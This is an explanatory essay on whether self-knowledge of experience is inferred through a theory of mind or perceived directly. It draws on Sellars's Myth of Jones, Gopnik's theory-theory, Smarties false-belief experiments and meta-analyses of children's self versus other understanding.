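# Is awareness of one's own experience a learned theory or direct perception? The developmental and cognitive evidence

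## What it means to say that awareness of experience is a theory

Self-knowledge, in philosophy and psychology, is a person's knowledge of their own mental states. For example, a patient in a dentist's waiting room notices that a tooth aches and, some minutes later, notices being bored. Noticing these states seems to take no effort. On the traditional account it takes none, because people have a special access to their own minds that they lack to anyone else's, and the patient simply becomes aware of the ache. *Reading One's Own Mind* (Nichols and Stich, 2004) points out that philosophers as different as Descartes and Locke agreed that people have this access. On the rival account, people know their own minds largely as they know other people's, by interpreting evidence with a theory they acquired in childhood. The patient would infer boredom from having read the same poster three times and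 repeatedly looking at the clock, but too quickly to notice making an inference.

Philosophers have often treated knowledge of one's own experience as especially secure, and some have made it the foundation of all other knowledge. If people know their experiences through a theory, that knowledge may not be so secure. Some philosophers go further and hold that the felt side of experience is only a posit of the theory.

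### The main terms

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of mental life, such as what it is like to see red or to be in pain. A patient with a toothache complains mostly about how it feels, which a dentist's description of the inflamed nerve leaves out.

Introspection is whatever process yields judgements about one's own current or just-past mental states and no one else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives the example of someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror. She has not introspected, since she could discover anyone's anger that way. Many philosophers add that introspection must be direct, or that it must detect a state that was already there, but including either condition in the definition would assume an answer to the question in dispute. Even the minimal definition implies that there would be no introspection if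 people judged their own minds by exactly the process they use on others, though no prominent account claims that they do.

A propositional attitude is a state, such as a belief or desire, whose content can be put in a "that" clause. For example, someone might believe that the dentist is late or hope that the dentist won't use the drill.

A theory of mind is the body of knowledge and skills that people use to attribute mental states and to predict and explain behaviour from them. Nichols and Stich imagine someone who wants ice cream and thinks that the corner shop is the nearest place to get it. An observer with a theory of mind can work out that she has this desire and this belief, which they call detecting, and then predict that she will walk to the shop, which they call reasoning. The dispute over self-knowledge is about detecting. Nichols (2000), in *The Mind's "I" and the Theory of Mind's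 "I"*, argues against the inference account but grants that people probably need a theory of mind to reason about their own future behaviour. People need not be able to put the "theory" into words. Some psychologists compare it to a scientific theory that the child revises as evidence comes in, and others to a special-purpose module.

### Theory-laden observation

The idea that theory can shape what feels like plain perception comes from the philosophy of science. In *Patterns of Discovery*, Hanson (1965) imagines two astronomers watching the dawn from a hill. Tycho Brahe believes that the sun circles a fixed earth, while Johannes Kepler believes that the earth turns. The same light reaches their eyes, and each could draw the same yellow-white disc. Yet Tycho sees the sun beginning its daily circuit, and Kepler sees the horizon dipping away from a stationary sun. Similarly, a physicist sees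 an X-ray tube where a child sees a complicated lamp bulb. Hanson calls observation "theory-laden" when prior knowledge shapes it in this way.

Hanson rejected the obvious reply that both astronomers see the same thing and then interpret it differently. He argued that nobody first takes in a pattern of colours and then adds an interpretation. A trained musician, for example, simply hears that the oboe is out of tune. So the immediacy of an observation does not prove that it is free of theory. But if Hanson is right, not every theory-laden observation involves a rapid, hidden inference. He regarded unconscious inference as something philosophers invent to save a favourite doctrine.

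An observation can depend on theory and still be good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer, whose reading is evidence of a patient's temperature only if we assume certain things about how thermometers work. These assumptions do no harm if they are true. Expertise can even let people observe what they would otherwise miss. *Theory Dependence and Observation* gives the example of a radiologist who observes an early tumour on an X-ray where a layman observes nothing.

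### Three claims

"Awareness of experience is a theory" can mean at least three things.

- **The process claim:** inference, and not direct access, produces people's judgements about their own minds.
- **The concept claim:** people acquire the concept of experience from a theory, or a theory supplies it, and they do not read it off experience itself.
- **The existence claim:** nothing has the properties that people ascribe to experience when they use the concept of phenomenal consciousness.

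The theory-theory of self-knowledge, whose best-known defender is the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, adds to the process claim that the inference uses the same theory of mind that people apply to others. Its main rival in psychology holds that a separate monitoring mechanism detects one's own mental states without using a theory of mind. Illusionism accepts the existence claim and adds that introspection makes phenomenal consciousness seem real, while phenomenal realists hold that it exists as it seems to.

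Nichols and Stich separate three versions of the process claim, which differ in what evidence the inference starts from. In the first, people have only their own observed behaviour and their memories to go on. This is very hard to believe, because someone can sit perfectly still and say what they are thinking about. The second, more cautious version adds some private evidence, but Nichols and Stich complain that its defenders have said almost nothing useful about what this evidence is. In the third, the mental states themselves are the evidence, and the theory of mind interprets them. This version is easier to believe, but it is rather close to the direct access that the inference account was supposed to replace.

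None of the three claims follows from another without further assumptions. If people know a state by inference, as the process claim says, the state may well exist, just as anaemia is real even though a doctor infers it from pale skin and tiredness. Someone might also have learned what boredom is by attending to boredom itself as a child, and still infer from their clock-watching that they are bored again. The process claim would then be true of that judgement, even though the concept claim would be false of their concept of boredom.

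The concept claim is equally weak by itself. A physicist can see at a glance that an anode is overheating, even though the concept of an anode comes from physics. Molecules and phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, both entered science as posits of a theory, but only molecules exist, because the theory that posited them was true and the phlogiston theory was false. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, describe an argument about belief with the same structure. Eliminativists, who deny that there are beliefs, hold that beliefs are posits of a folk theory and that this theory is radically false, and they need both premises to reach their conclusion.

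Finally, even if the existence claim is true, introspection need not involve inference from a theory of mind. A built-in mechanism might detect brain states directly but misrepresent them, much as two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who know they are equal. The existence claim comes closer to establishing the concept claim, because if nothing has the properties in question, nobody can have learned the concept from an instance of them. But the concept could still have come from a quirk of the built-in mechanism rather than from a theory.

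### Attitudes and experiences

Philosophers most often cite two kinds of state as targets of introspection: attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, and conscious experiences, such as images and sensations. A patient's belief that the dentist closes at six has no obvious feel and persists during sleep, while a toothache is nearly all feel. Boredom lies somewhere between, since it feels like something and also involves wanting to be elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two groups may overlap, that writers are sometimes unclear about which they mean, and that one mechanism need not serve both.

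Much of the psychological evidence is about beliefs and desires, whereas the existence claim is about experiences. Even Gilbert Ryle, a philosopher who tied self-knowledge closely to outward behaviour, accepted that people have twinges and tickles that no onlooker could detect. Evidence that people infer their own beliefs would be relevant to pain only if there were reason to think that people come to know about their beliefs and their pains in the same way.

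### Sellars and the story of Jones

Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) is the classic statement of the idea that people's concepts of their own minds resemble the concepts of a theory. Sellars, an American philosopher, was attacking what he called the Myth of the Given. The given is a supposed layer of facts that a person can know without inference or any other knowledge, and against which every other factual claim is ultimately judged. McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, stresses that Sellars was attacking this traditional empiricist picture of experience, not empiricism in general.

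Sellars began with the sense-datum theorists, who held that what a person is aware of in perception is a private item such as a patch of red. He found that they had committed themselves to three propositions:

- A. Sensing a red patch entails knowing, without inference, that it is red.
- B. Nobody has to learn how to sense.
- C. People do have to learn how to know that a thing is of some kind.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. Sellars resolved the conflict by separating sensation from knowledge. A baby can have a sensation of a red triangle without seeing that anything is red or triangular.

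Sellars's deeper argument is that observational knowledge presupposes other knowledge. Suppose someone looks at a lawn and says "This is green". For the remark to express knowledge, he argued, the speaker must know that such remarks are reliable signs of green things in normal conditions. The speaker does not infer that the lawn is green, but the judgement still rests on that other knowledge. Defenders of the given had assumed that knowledge which presupposes other knowledge must be inferred, and Sellars thought this assumption was part of the myth.

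Sellars held that one must already have the concept of a sort of thing to notice it, so one cannot get the concept by noticing. This makes it puzzling how anyone acquired concepts of experience, such as the concept of a toothache. Only S can use the sentence "S has a toothache" to make a report, though anyone can use it to state a fact.

Sellars answered with what he called a piece of anthropological science fiction. He imagined ancestors whose language, which he named Rylean after Ryle, describes only public objects and public behaviour. These people can say what would happen if something else happened, and they can discuss what one another's statements mean and whether they are true. They also devise rough theories about unobserved causes, but they have no concept of a thought or a sensation.

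Then a genius called Jones appears. He wonders why people behave intelligently even when they are silent, not just when they talk their way through a task. He theorizes that spoken words are the end of a process that begins inside the speaker, and he models the inner part on speech itself. The likeness is limited, since the inner speech involves no hidden tongue and makes no sound. Jones calls these inner episodes thoughts, and because they are modeled on speech, they can be about things, just as sentences can.

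Jones teaches the theory to the others. Tom concludes from Dick's behaviour that Dick is thinking that it will rain, and Dick can draw the same conclusion about himself from the same behaviour. Jones then applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour supports this, and frowns when it does not. After enough of this training, Dick can say fairly reliably what he is thinking without observing his own behaviour, so a language that people had used only to theorise can now also be used to report their thoughts.

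Jones later posits a second kind of inner state, the sense impression, to explain why it sometimes looks to a person as though a red triangle were there when none is. This time his model is a replica of the missing object, something like a red triangular wafer. He again restricts the model. The impression is a state of the perceiver and is not itself red or triangular, but impressions resemble and differ from one another in the way that visible colours and shapes do. With training, people learn to report impressions too. Sellars deliberately kept impressions separate from thoughts because he thought that philosophers since Descartes had confused the two.

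Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, judged Sellars's Myth of Jones the most influential philosophical science fiction of its half-century in epistemology and the philosophy of mind. *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* explains that Sellars needed only a coherent alternative to the view that concepts of the mental are either innate or abstracted directly from one's own mental states. The story is not a conjecture about prehistory, because it only has to be possible to show that we need not accept either account.

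Critics have doubted even that. Ausonio Marras found the story incoherent, and Roderick Chisholm and Timm Triplett thought it too implausible to take seriously. The main question is whether people could discuss what their sentences mean without any idea of what a thought is. Sellars held that meaning belongs first to spoken words, and that Jones extends it to thoughts by analogy. But if understanding what a speaker means already involves understanding what the speaker thinks, Jones's neighbours had the concept of a thought before he supposedly invented it.

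Nichols and Stich trace the theory-theory of self-knowledge to this essay. That attribution is more accurate for the concept claim than for the process claim, because Dick eventually reports his thoughts without inferring them from his behavior. The story does not support the existence claim. Sellars compared people's thoughts to the impacts of molecules in a gas, which exist even though they are unobserved when the theory introduces them. He also described the language of impressions as embodying a discovery.

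### What evidence could show

Sellars left open whether any actual child resembles Dick. The natural way to test the process claim is to compare self-knowledge with knowledge of others. If people use one theory of mind for both, children should make the same mistakes about themselves as about other people and stop making them at about the same age, and a condition that impairs one ability should impair the other. A child who could report her own states long before anyone else's, or a patient who had lost only one of the abilities, would be evidence for a monitoring mechanism. Neither parallel development nor a gap between the abilities would be decisive, because separate abilities may mature together if both need the same memory or grammar, and a child may do better on her own case merely because she has more evidence about it.

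Adults' errors also bear on the process claim. People sometimes confabulate, meaning that they sincerely give a false account of their own mind or behaviour without being aware of making it up. They cannot have read the account off a state that was not there, and inference from a theory is an obvious candidate for its source. Such cases could show that inference can feel exactly like direct access, but not how people arrive at true accounts.

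Testing the claim that awareness of experience depends on a concept requires evidence about how children acquire that concept. Researchers can use what children say about thoughts and appearances to study when the concept develops and what develops with it. They can study people who gained access to language late to see how far its development depends on conversation, and survey which beings people credit with experiences to see whether its content is the same across ages and cultures. If children acquired the concept piece by piece, in an order that depended on what else they had learned, it would look like part of a theory. However, a child may have a concept and lack the words for it. Tests that don't require description avoid this problem, but a child may pass them without using the concept. An infant who asks for help when unsure is showing metacognition, the monitoring and control of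 one's own cognition, but she may be responding to the uncertainty without judging that she is uncertain, much as a thermostat responds to cold without thinking about the temperature.

The existence claim is the hardest to establish with any of these methods. Surveys can help establish what people mean by experience, which anyone who denies that it exists has to know. Errors can lower our confidence in introspection, but a person who misdescribes a pain is usually still in pain. The conclusion that there is no phenomenal consciousness requires a further premise that no experiment establishes by itself. One such premise is that a complete explanation of why people believe they have experiences would not mention experiences and would leave no other reason to believe in them.

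## Children's reports of what they themselves believed a moment ago

Three-year-olds often misreport what they believed seconds earlier. Psychologists usually demonstrate this error with the unexpected-contents task, in which a familiar container turns out to hold something else. The error is perhaps the best-known evidence for the process claim.

### The unexpected-contents task

*Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) describes the usual procedure. An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, which are sugar-coated chocolates, and asks what is in it. The child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube to show the child that it holds pencils, closes it with the pencils inside, and asks the child what she thought was in it when she first saw it. About 70% of three-year-olds say "pencils", although they said "Smarties" less than ten seconds before.

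*Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987) reported one of the first studies to ask children both what they themselves had believed and what someone else would believe. Gopnik and Janet Astington published another in 1988. As Nichols and Stich describe it, Gopnik and Astington showed children a candy box with pencils in it and asked what a child called Nicky, who hadn't looked inside, would think it contained. They also asked what the children themselves had thought before the box was opened, which is called the self question. Children who got one question wrong tended to get the other wrong too. According to Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, children did better on the self question in the 1987 study and better on the question about someone else in the 1988 study. In his own pooled analyses, he found that the difference depends on age.

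The failure rate varies considerably between studies. In *Acting and Planning on the Basis of a False Belief*, Atance and O'Neill (2004) tested 63 children aged 3 years 1 month to 3 years 11 months with two containers each, and the children passed the self question half the time. Most four- and five-year-olds pass. In *Video Reminders in a Representational Change Task*, Zelazo and Boseovski (2001) point out that children tested twice on false-belief tasks often get different results, so a single answer is weak evidence about any one child. The evidence that children improve with age is much stronger.

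Gopnik (2004), in *Finding our inner scientist*, reports that three-year-olds will say they always thought there were pencils in the box and that everyone else will think so too. Children who fail give answers like these rather than saying they can't remember.

### Pretending, seeing and wanting

Gopnik and Slaughter (1991), in *Young children's understanding of changes in their mental states*, tested whether three-year-olds have the same trouble with states other than belief. In each task they put a child into one mental state, changed it, and asked the child to report the original one. In one task, the child pretended that an empty glass held orange juice. The experimenter then turned the glass over, and the child pretended that it held hot chocolate. Three-year-olds could nearly always say what they had pretended first. In another task, children closed their eyes and thought of a blue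 dog, then of a red balloon. Over 80% correctly reported what they had thought of first, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Three-year-olds also reported their past perceptions extremely well.

The children had more trouble reporting past desires. The experimenters went to a daycare centre just before snack time and asked children whether they were hungry. The hungry ones said yes and ate as much as they wanted. When the experimenters then asked whether they had been hungry before the snack, between 30% and 40% of the three-year-olds said no. This was a poor result, since guessing would produce a wrong answer half the time. Past intentions were about as hard to report as past desires, and past beliefs were slightly harder. Four-year-olds could generally report all of these states.

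Gopnik and Graf (1988) had children find out what was in a drawer by seeing it, being told, or working it out from a simple clue, then asked them how they knew what was there. Three-year-olds often said they had seen an object that they had only been told about. Four-year-olds mostly answered correctly.

In 1994 Gopnik and the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff ranked these results by difficulty and compared them with results from studies of how children understand other people. Children understood pretence, imagination and simple perception before the age of three, desire between three and four, and false beliefs and the sources of beliefs only after four. Gopnik and Meltzoff gave the same ages for children's own states as for other people's. They treated this match as their main evidence that children use one theory to understand both, although different researchers had often tested the two with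 quite different tasks.

All these questions were about states that had just passed, and most were about propositional attitudes. Nobody asked the children about pain, or about what an experience was like while they were having it. The perception questions concerned what a child had seen, not how it had looked to her. Hunger was the closest state to a bodily sensation, but the researchers were interested in it as a desire for food. Seeing and imagining, which are much closer to phenomenal consciousness than believing is, were among the states that three-year-olds reported best. A theory-theorist can reply that children acquire a theory of seeing earlier, and children of two and a half can indeed work out what a person on the other side of a card sees. But the errors that make the theory-theory attractive are mostly about beliefs.

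### Gopnik's argument

Gopnik based a general argument about self-knowledge on these findings in *How we know our minds* (1993), a paper for philosophers as well as psychologists. Her argument is roughly as follows.

1. Adults believe that they know their own mental states directly from experience, and other people's only by inference.
2. If that were so, young children should be able to report their own recent states even when they cannot work out anyone else's.
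3. Many three-year-olds are consistently wrong about some of their own immediately past states, and they have similar difficulty with other people's.
4. At about four, children begin to understand that the mind represents the world and can therefore misrepresent it. Their answers improve for themselves and for others.
5. The best explanation is that they use one theory of mind for both, and that the theory has changed.
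6. The feeling that self-knowledge is direct is no evidence against this, because experts have the same feeling about things that they infer.

Gopnik also has to explain why people feel so strongly that they perceive their own minds directly. A beginner at chess has to trace the diagonal to find out whether a bishop attacks the queen, while a strong player seems just to see it. Gopnik suggests that adults are experts about the mind in the same way, having applied their theory so often that they no longer notice applying it and its conclusions feel like perceptions.

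If this is right, people's sense that they just know what they are thinking does not refute the theory-theory. But the analogy does not support the theory-theory either, since self-knowledge would also feel direct if it were direct. The cases also differ, because the chess player can remember having to trace the diagonal, but nobody remembers having to work out that they wanted a biscuit. Gopnik could fairly answer that hardly anyone remembers much from the age of three.

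Vision is another case in which inference feels direct. In her 2004 essay on children's learning in general, Gopnik explains that the brain works out a three-dimensional scene from flat patterns of light on the two retinas by making assumptions about how such patterns arise. A View-Master, a toy that shows each eye a slightly different photograph, violates those assumptions, and the viewer sees a solid Taj Mahal that isn't there. So hidden computation can produce a compelling, and sometimes false, impression of direct contact. However, Gopnik presumes that evolution built these assumptions into the visual system, and nobody uses them to interpret other people. If self-knowledge were inferred only in the way that depth is, it might come from a built-in monitoring mechanism. For the theory-theorist to be right, the inference must draw on the same theory that people apply to others, and the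 developmental evidence has to show that it does.

Three-year-olds might have direct access to their thoughts even if that evidence shows that they lack the concept of a false belief. They could be aware of a thought but unable to describe it as something they wrongly believed, just as someone who has never heard of an oboe can hear one but cannot report that she heard an oboe. A commentator on *How we know our minds* took this view, arguing that three-year-olds are directly aware of what they think but do not yet understand that a thought represents something else. On this reading, the task is evidence about how children acquire the concept of belief, but does not settle how they find out what they believe.

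### The Cartesian buzz

Gopnik suggested that, besides observing their own behaviour, people may "detect certain kinds of internal cognitive activity in a vague and unspecified way". She called what they detect the Cartesian buzz, after Descartes. The idea seems to be that a child sitting quietly can sense that something is going on in her mind and then uses her theory of mind to interpret it, much as someone who hears thumps through the ceiling might conclude that the neighbours are moving a wardrobe.

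The buzz helps explain how people can report thoughts that they have done nothing to reveal. But thumps differ in ways that make one explanation more likely than another, and Gopnik does not explain how the buzz of wanting to go to Paris would differ from the buzz of wanting to go to Rome. Nichols and Stich complained about this gap.

The suggestion also limits what Gopnik's argument could establish. She says the buzz may result from genuine psychological perception, so she allows for some inner awareness that the theory does not create. Her subtitle applies the word "illusion" to first-person knowledge of intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way a thought is about something. Her claim is about how a child knows that she thinks there are pencils in the box. Someone could accept that claim and still hold that the child feels the buzz, or a toothache, directly.

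### Whether the children forget

From the start, psychologists have tried to explain the children's errors without assuming that they lack a concept. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer tested three such explanations: that children fail to retain the essential facts, that they do not know what people normally expect to find in such a container, and that they misunderstand the test question. They argued for a conceptual deficit instead. The second explanation is hard to believe, because nearly all the children say "Smarties" when they first see the tube. The other two have lasted longer.

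Ordinary forgetfulness cannot be the whole explanation, because three-year-olds can recall events from some time ago, and Gopnik and Slaughter's subjects remembered the orange juice and the blue dog. Barreau and Morton propose that when a child first sees the tube, she stores the information that it holds Smarties in working memory, the small store for whatever a person is dealing with at the moment. On their account, an older child who then sees the pencils can keep both pieces of information and mark one as something she thought and the other as something she saw. A three-year-old has less room and does not mark them unless the situation prompts her to, so the new information overwrites the old. This is usually harmless, because a child who wants to know what is in a tube no longer needs the wrong answer.

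Barreau and Morton think this explains why pretence is easier. A child who treats a banana as a telephone has to keep the pretence marked as a pretence, usually with the help of an adult playing along. They also note that someone who had lost the original belief could reconstruct it by reasoning that Smarties tubes normally contain Smarties, but that three-year-olds don't seem able to do this. An adult who did so would be inferring her own past belief, much as the theory-theory describes, but only because her memory had failed.

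Barreau and Morton tested the account by giving children a chance to store the first belief before anything contradicted it. After the child had said "Smarties", the experimenter emptied the tube into a bag without letting her see the contents, showed her that the tube was now empty, and put it away. The child said that the bag held Smarties, and the experimenter then showed her that it held marbles. Children were better at reporting what they had thought was in the tube than what they had thought was in the bag, as the researchers had predicted. They also improved when they repeated the task a week later with different objects.

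The result suggests that three-year-olds can recover a past belief when the task makes fewer demands on memory. But the tube question may also be easier because the child never sees marbles in the tube. She has to work backwards from the bag to realise that her belief about the tube was false, and if she doesn't, she can say "Smarties" without attributing any mistake to herself.

Peter Mitchell and Hazel Lacohée tried giving children a reminder by having them post a picture of Smarties into a toy postbox before they saw the pencils. Norman Freeman and Lacohée later asked children what they had thought was in the tube when they posted the picture, and most answered correctly. Lacohée also tried real Smarties in place of the picture, and in one experiment let the children eat them. Lacohée described children with their mouths full of chocolate insisting that they had thought the tube held pencils.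 Barreau and Morton report that the picture produced 86% correct answers, while the real sweets raised the score only from 30% to 44%.

Children who posted a picture were probably not just naming the picture instead of their earlier belief. If they had been, posting real sweets should have worked just as well, because children remembered what they had posted equally well in both cases. A more serious problem is that the effect has not been reliable. According to Zelazo and Boseovski, Mitchell himself twice failed to reproduce it, and another group found no benefit when children drew the supposed contents, even though they remembered their drawings.

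Zelazo and Boseovski tried reminding children of their mistake by showing them a video of themselves making it. They tested 50 children between three and four and a half years old, after teaching them how a video camera works. Each child saw four misleading containers, such as a crayon box with a penny in it. Half of the children then watched themselves saying what they had expected to find, and the others watched a woman say an unrelated word. The children who had watched themselves could repeat what they had said on the tape, but when asked what they had thought was in the box, they typically still gave its real contents. A similar study by Saltmarsh and Mitchell (1999) found that video did help, so reminders can work. But children who have just repeated their own words and still answer wrongly have not simply forgotten what happened.

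### Whether they misunderstand the question

Three-year-olds might take "What did you think was in here?" as a clumsy way of asking what is in there, in which case "pencils" would be a sensible answer. Researchers can check this by asking instead what the child said, since saying something is a public event and "say" is a more familiar word than "think". Barreau and Morton report that this change made no difference in earlier studies. In their second experiment, Zelazo and Boseovski also asked children what they had said, and the video did not help them answer that question either.

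These results are evidence against the explanation that children are simply confused about the word "think". They are also awkward for Gopnik's account, because the child said the word aloud, and remembering a spoken word should not require a theory of mind. A theory-theorist can answer that a false statement misrepresents the world just as a false belief does. Children who cannot understand how they could have believed that a tube of pencils contained Smarties may find it equally hard to understand how they could have said so.

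Atance and O'Neill found a way to ask about a belief without mentioning it. After a child had said that a box contained crayons, the experimenter suggested that she fetch some paper to draw on. When she came back, the experimenter showed her that the box held candles. He or she then asked the child the self question, followed by why she had gone to get the paper. In another version, the child fetched a cup for a juice box that turned out to contain sand. Fetching a cup made sense only if she had expected juice, so explaining why she had done it gave a child who had merely misheard the self question an obvious chance to correct her answer.

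Children gave an acceptable explanation of what they had done on only 19% of the 63 trials in which they had failed the self question, compared with 65% of the trials in which they had passed it. Even answers as simple as "for drawing" or "because I was thirsty" counted as acceptable. Some children said they had fetched the cup because there was sand in the box. A third of the children gave no explanation or said they didn't know, and only five explanations after a failed question mentioned a false belief. Further experiments ruled out several other interpretations, and children did no better when they had planned the action themselves.

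So the difficulty extends beyond one oddly worded question. But it isn't clear that the children who passed were thinking about false beliefs. Only six of their 39 acceptable explanations mentioned a false belief, and most of the rest mentioned a goal or a desire. And if a child's memory of the crayons had been overwritten, as Barreau and Morton suppose, the child might also be unable to explain why they got the paper.

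This kind of criticism applies to false-belief tasks generally. Bloom and German (2000) object mainly to the version in which a character looks for an object in the wrong place, but they say the same arguments apply to questions about the child's own past belief. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, describes a long dispute between empiricists, who think four-year-olds pass because they have acquired a real concept of belief, and nativists, who attribute younger children's failures to performance problems.

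### Whether present knowledge gets in the way

When children answer wrongly, they nearly always report what they now know to be in the box. Adults make a milder version of this mistake, known as hindsight bias, when they learn how something turned out and then overestimate how well they had foreseen it. Three-year-olds may have a strong form of the same bias. If so, they have the concept of a false belief and retain some trace of their earlier belief, but their current knowledge overrides it.

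This would explain why the snack made children deny that they had been hungry, and why pretence was easy: the glass never held orange juice or hot chocolate, so neither answer had the advantage of being true. The explanation also fits evidence that children who are better at holding back a response, following rules and keeping things in mind do better on theory-of-mind tasks, although Zelazo and Boseovski caution that this evidence is only correlational.

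If children's present knowledge keeps them from reporting their earlier belief, they should do better when that knowledge becomes less vivid. On half of their trials, Zelazo and Boseovski waited ten minutes between showing children what was really in the box and showing them the video. The wait should have made the real contents less vivid, and the video should have strengthened the memory of the mistake, but the children still typically failed. This is evidence against a simple version of the explanation, though the bias could last longer than ten minutes, as hindsight bias in adults can.

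The hindsight explanation is also hard to distinguish from Gopnik's, because both predict that children will answer with what they know to be true. On Gopnik's account, children who answer "pencils" do not understand that beliefs can be false and so have no other answer to give, whereas on the hindsight explanation they understand this but cannot apply it.

### Gopnik's reply

The journal published *How we know our minds* with many commentaries, twelve of which offered some explanation of this general kind. Gopnik replied that she had predicted this and was "not too perturbed". She pointed out that each critic had a different explanation, so if there was an alternative to the theory-theory, it was not an obvious one.

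This was a fair complaint about the opposing views in 1993, but it is not a strong argument, because a task can be hard for several reasons at once. For example, Barreau and Morton hold that either a small working memory or a failure to mark the source of information would be enough to make a child fail.

Gopnik has better evidence in studies that try to teach children about belief. If three-year-olds lack a theory, showing them evidence for it should help. In her 2004 essay, she describes an experiment in which researchers showed children that, contrary to their predictions, someone who sees the closed candy box says there are candies in it. A month later, these children were more likely to understand false beliefs than children who had not seen the evidence. Meltzoff and Gopnik (2013), in *Learning about the mind from evidence*, add that such training improved children's grasp of where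 beliefs come from and of the difference between appearance and reality, and that it worked best when children had to explain the evidence rather than just describe it.

A few lessons about other people's mistakes would not obviously enlarge a child's working memory or help her say how she came to know something. A new understanding of belief would explain both improvements. Still, Meltzoff and Gopnik acknowledge that the training might only have hastened a change that was coming anyway. And even if a child learns about belief from evidence, she may not have to use that evidence, or anything like it, each time she reports a belief of her own.

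## Whether children know their own minds before they know other minds

If children understand their own minds through the theory they apply to other people, they should be about equally good at both, but if they have direct access to their own minds, they should understand those first. Many psychologists have compared children's understanding of their own minds with their understanding of others', and there are now enough results to pool.

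A third account, simulation theory, also predicts that self-knowledge comes first. On this view, people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position and noticing what they would think or feel, so they must be able to recognise a state in themselves before they can attribute it to someone else.

### The pooled false-belief studies

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 591 experimental conditions from 77 articles on false belief. To compare self and other fairly, they excluded tasks that had no version about the child's own belief, which left 117 conditions with a self question and 118 with an other question. Children moved from mostly wrong to mostly right answers at about the same age on both questions. The overall difference was not significant (p = .18), and scores at the younger ages were virtually identical.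 Wellman and colleagues took this as evidence against simulation theory, and theory-theorists have relied on it since.

However, the same data contained weak evidence that the difference between the questions changed with age (p = .07). Sobel calculated that this effect was small (f = 0.12), but thought it worth pursuing because so much theory depended on there being no difference. He also pointed out that the 2001 analysis had not accounted for the size of each sample.

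Sobel read 756 articles and datasets and kept 91, which gave him 244 conditions with children between three and five years old. He analyzed them once in the same way as Wellman and colleagues and once with a measure that allowed for sample size. In both analyses, the younger children did better on the question about themselves. With age, children caught up on the question about someone else and then did better on it. He found the same pattern in the 37 papers (70 conditions) that had put both questions to the same children, and again in 1,231 children whom his own laboratory had tested between 2001 and 2012, mostly with a crayon box full of birthday candles.

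The effects are small. In the 244 conditions, age and type of question together explained 28% of the variation in scores, and allowing the gap between the questions to vary with age raised this to 29%. With each month of age, the odds of passing the self question relative to the other question fell by about 4% in the full set, 6% in the studies that asked the same children both, and 4% in the laboratory sample. Nearly three-quarters of the laboratory sample were four-year-olds, and overall 55% of answers to the other question were right, against 52% for the self question. The age at which the advantage switches is also uncertain. Calculated from Sobel's rounded coefficients, it is roughly four in the studies that asked the same children both questions, but closer to five in the full set.

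An effect of this size is easy to miss. Sobel drew 10,000 random samples from his 1,231 children to see how often an ordinary experiment would detect it. About one in ten simulated experiments did with 30 children in each age group, and fewer than half did with 200. The real studies that included both questions had about 35 children per condition, so it is not surprising that the 1987 and 1988 studies came to opposite conclusions.

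The order of the questions does not seem to explain the pattern. In Sobel's laboratory the experimenter always asked about the other person first, so a young child who got that question wrong and then changed her answer would have got the self question right. But children who had answered the first question correctly were about as likely to switch (36%) as those who had not (34%). The pattern also appeared in 37 conditions from other laboratories that asked the self question first.

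The data also give theory-theory some support. Among children of the same age, those who passed the question about themselves had about 2.7 times the odds of passing the question about another person. A single theory of mind, applied to both self and others, would explain this, but so would a good memory or a good grasp of the experimenter's English. Many researchers have assumed that the two questions measure the same thing. Sobel had to exclude 63 papers because they reported only a combined score for self and other, and another 110 because they had mixed that score with other false-belief tests.

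### Knowing that one doesn't know

The self question is about a belief the child has just given up. Asking her whether she knows what is in a closed box is a better test of direct access, because it is about her current state.

Children talk about their own ignorance early. In *'I Don't Know'*, Harris, Yang and Cui (2017) searched the recorded speech of two English-speaking children and one Mandarin-speaking child, from late infancy to age three, for the verb "know". All three children used it to claim knowledge, to deny it and to ask about it. According to Sobel, they were more likely to say that they didn't know something than to tell someone else "you don't know", and more likely to ask whether other people knew something than whether they themselves did.

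This is what we would expect if two-year-olds could detect their own ignorance before anyone else's, but the evidence comes from only three children. Ordinary conversation gives a child many more reasons to say "I don't know" than "you don't know", since adults are always asking her questions and she seldom has grounds to contradict them. Children may also first use "I don't know" to avoid answering.

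Experiments avoid some of these problems. Around 1990, four groups of researchers let a child, or someone else, look into a box and then asked the child who knew what was inside, with conflicting results. Heinz Wimmer and colleagues found that half of their three-year-olds answered correctly about themselves but only 13% about another child, whereas Chris Pratt and Peter Bryant found 81% and 75%. Pratt and Bryant attributed the difference to the long question that Wimmer's group had asked ("Do you know what is in the box, or do you not know that?"). But Ted Ruffman and David Olson had used a short question and still found a large gap between self and other.

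Gonzales (2015), in *The Role of Introspection in Children's Developing Theory of Mind*, suspected a different flaw. In all four studies, either the child or the other person had looked in the box, but never both. A child who could tell only whether she herself knew could answer correctly about the other person by giving the opposite answer. This would hide a real difference between children's ability to judge their own knowledge and their ability to judge someone else's.

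Gonzales therefore tested children's awareness of their own knowledge and of someone else's separately. In the self version, the experimenter showed the child what was in one box but not what was in a second, then asked about each box, "Do you know what is in the box?" In the doll version, a doll looked into one box but not the other, the child saw into neither, and the experimenter reminded the child where the doll had looked. To pass, a child had to say yes for one box and no for the other. In the first study, which tested 66 children, 53% of three-year-olds passed for themselves and 34% for the doll. Among four-year-olds, 79% passed for themselves and 58% for the doll, and among five-year-olds, 93% passed for each. Children reached a 50% chance of passing at about 39 months for themselves and 46 months for the doll.

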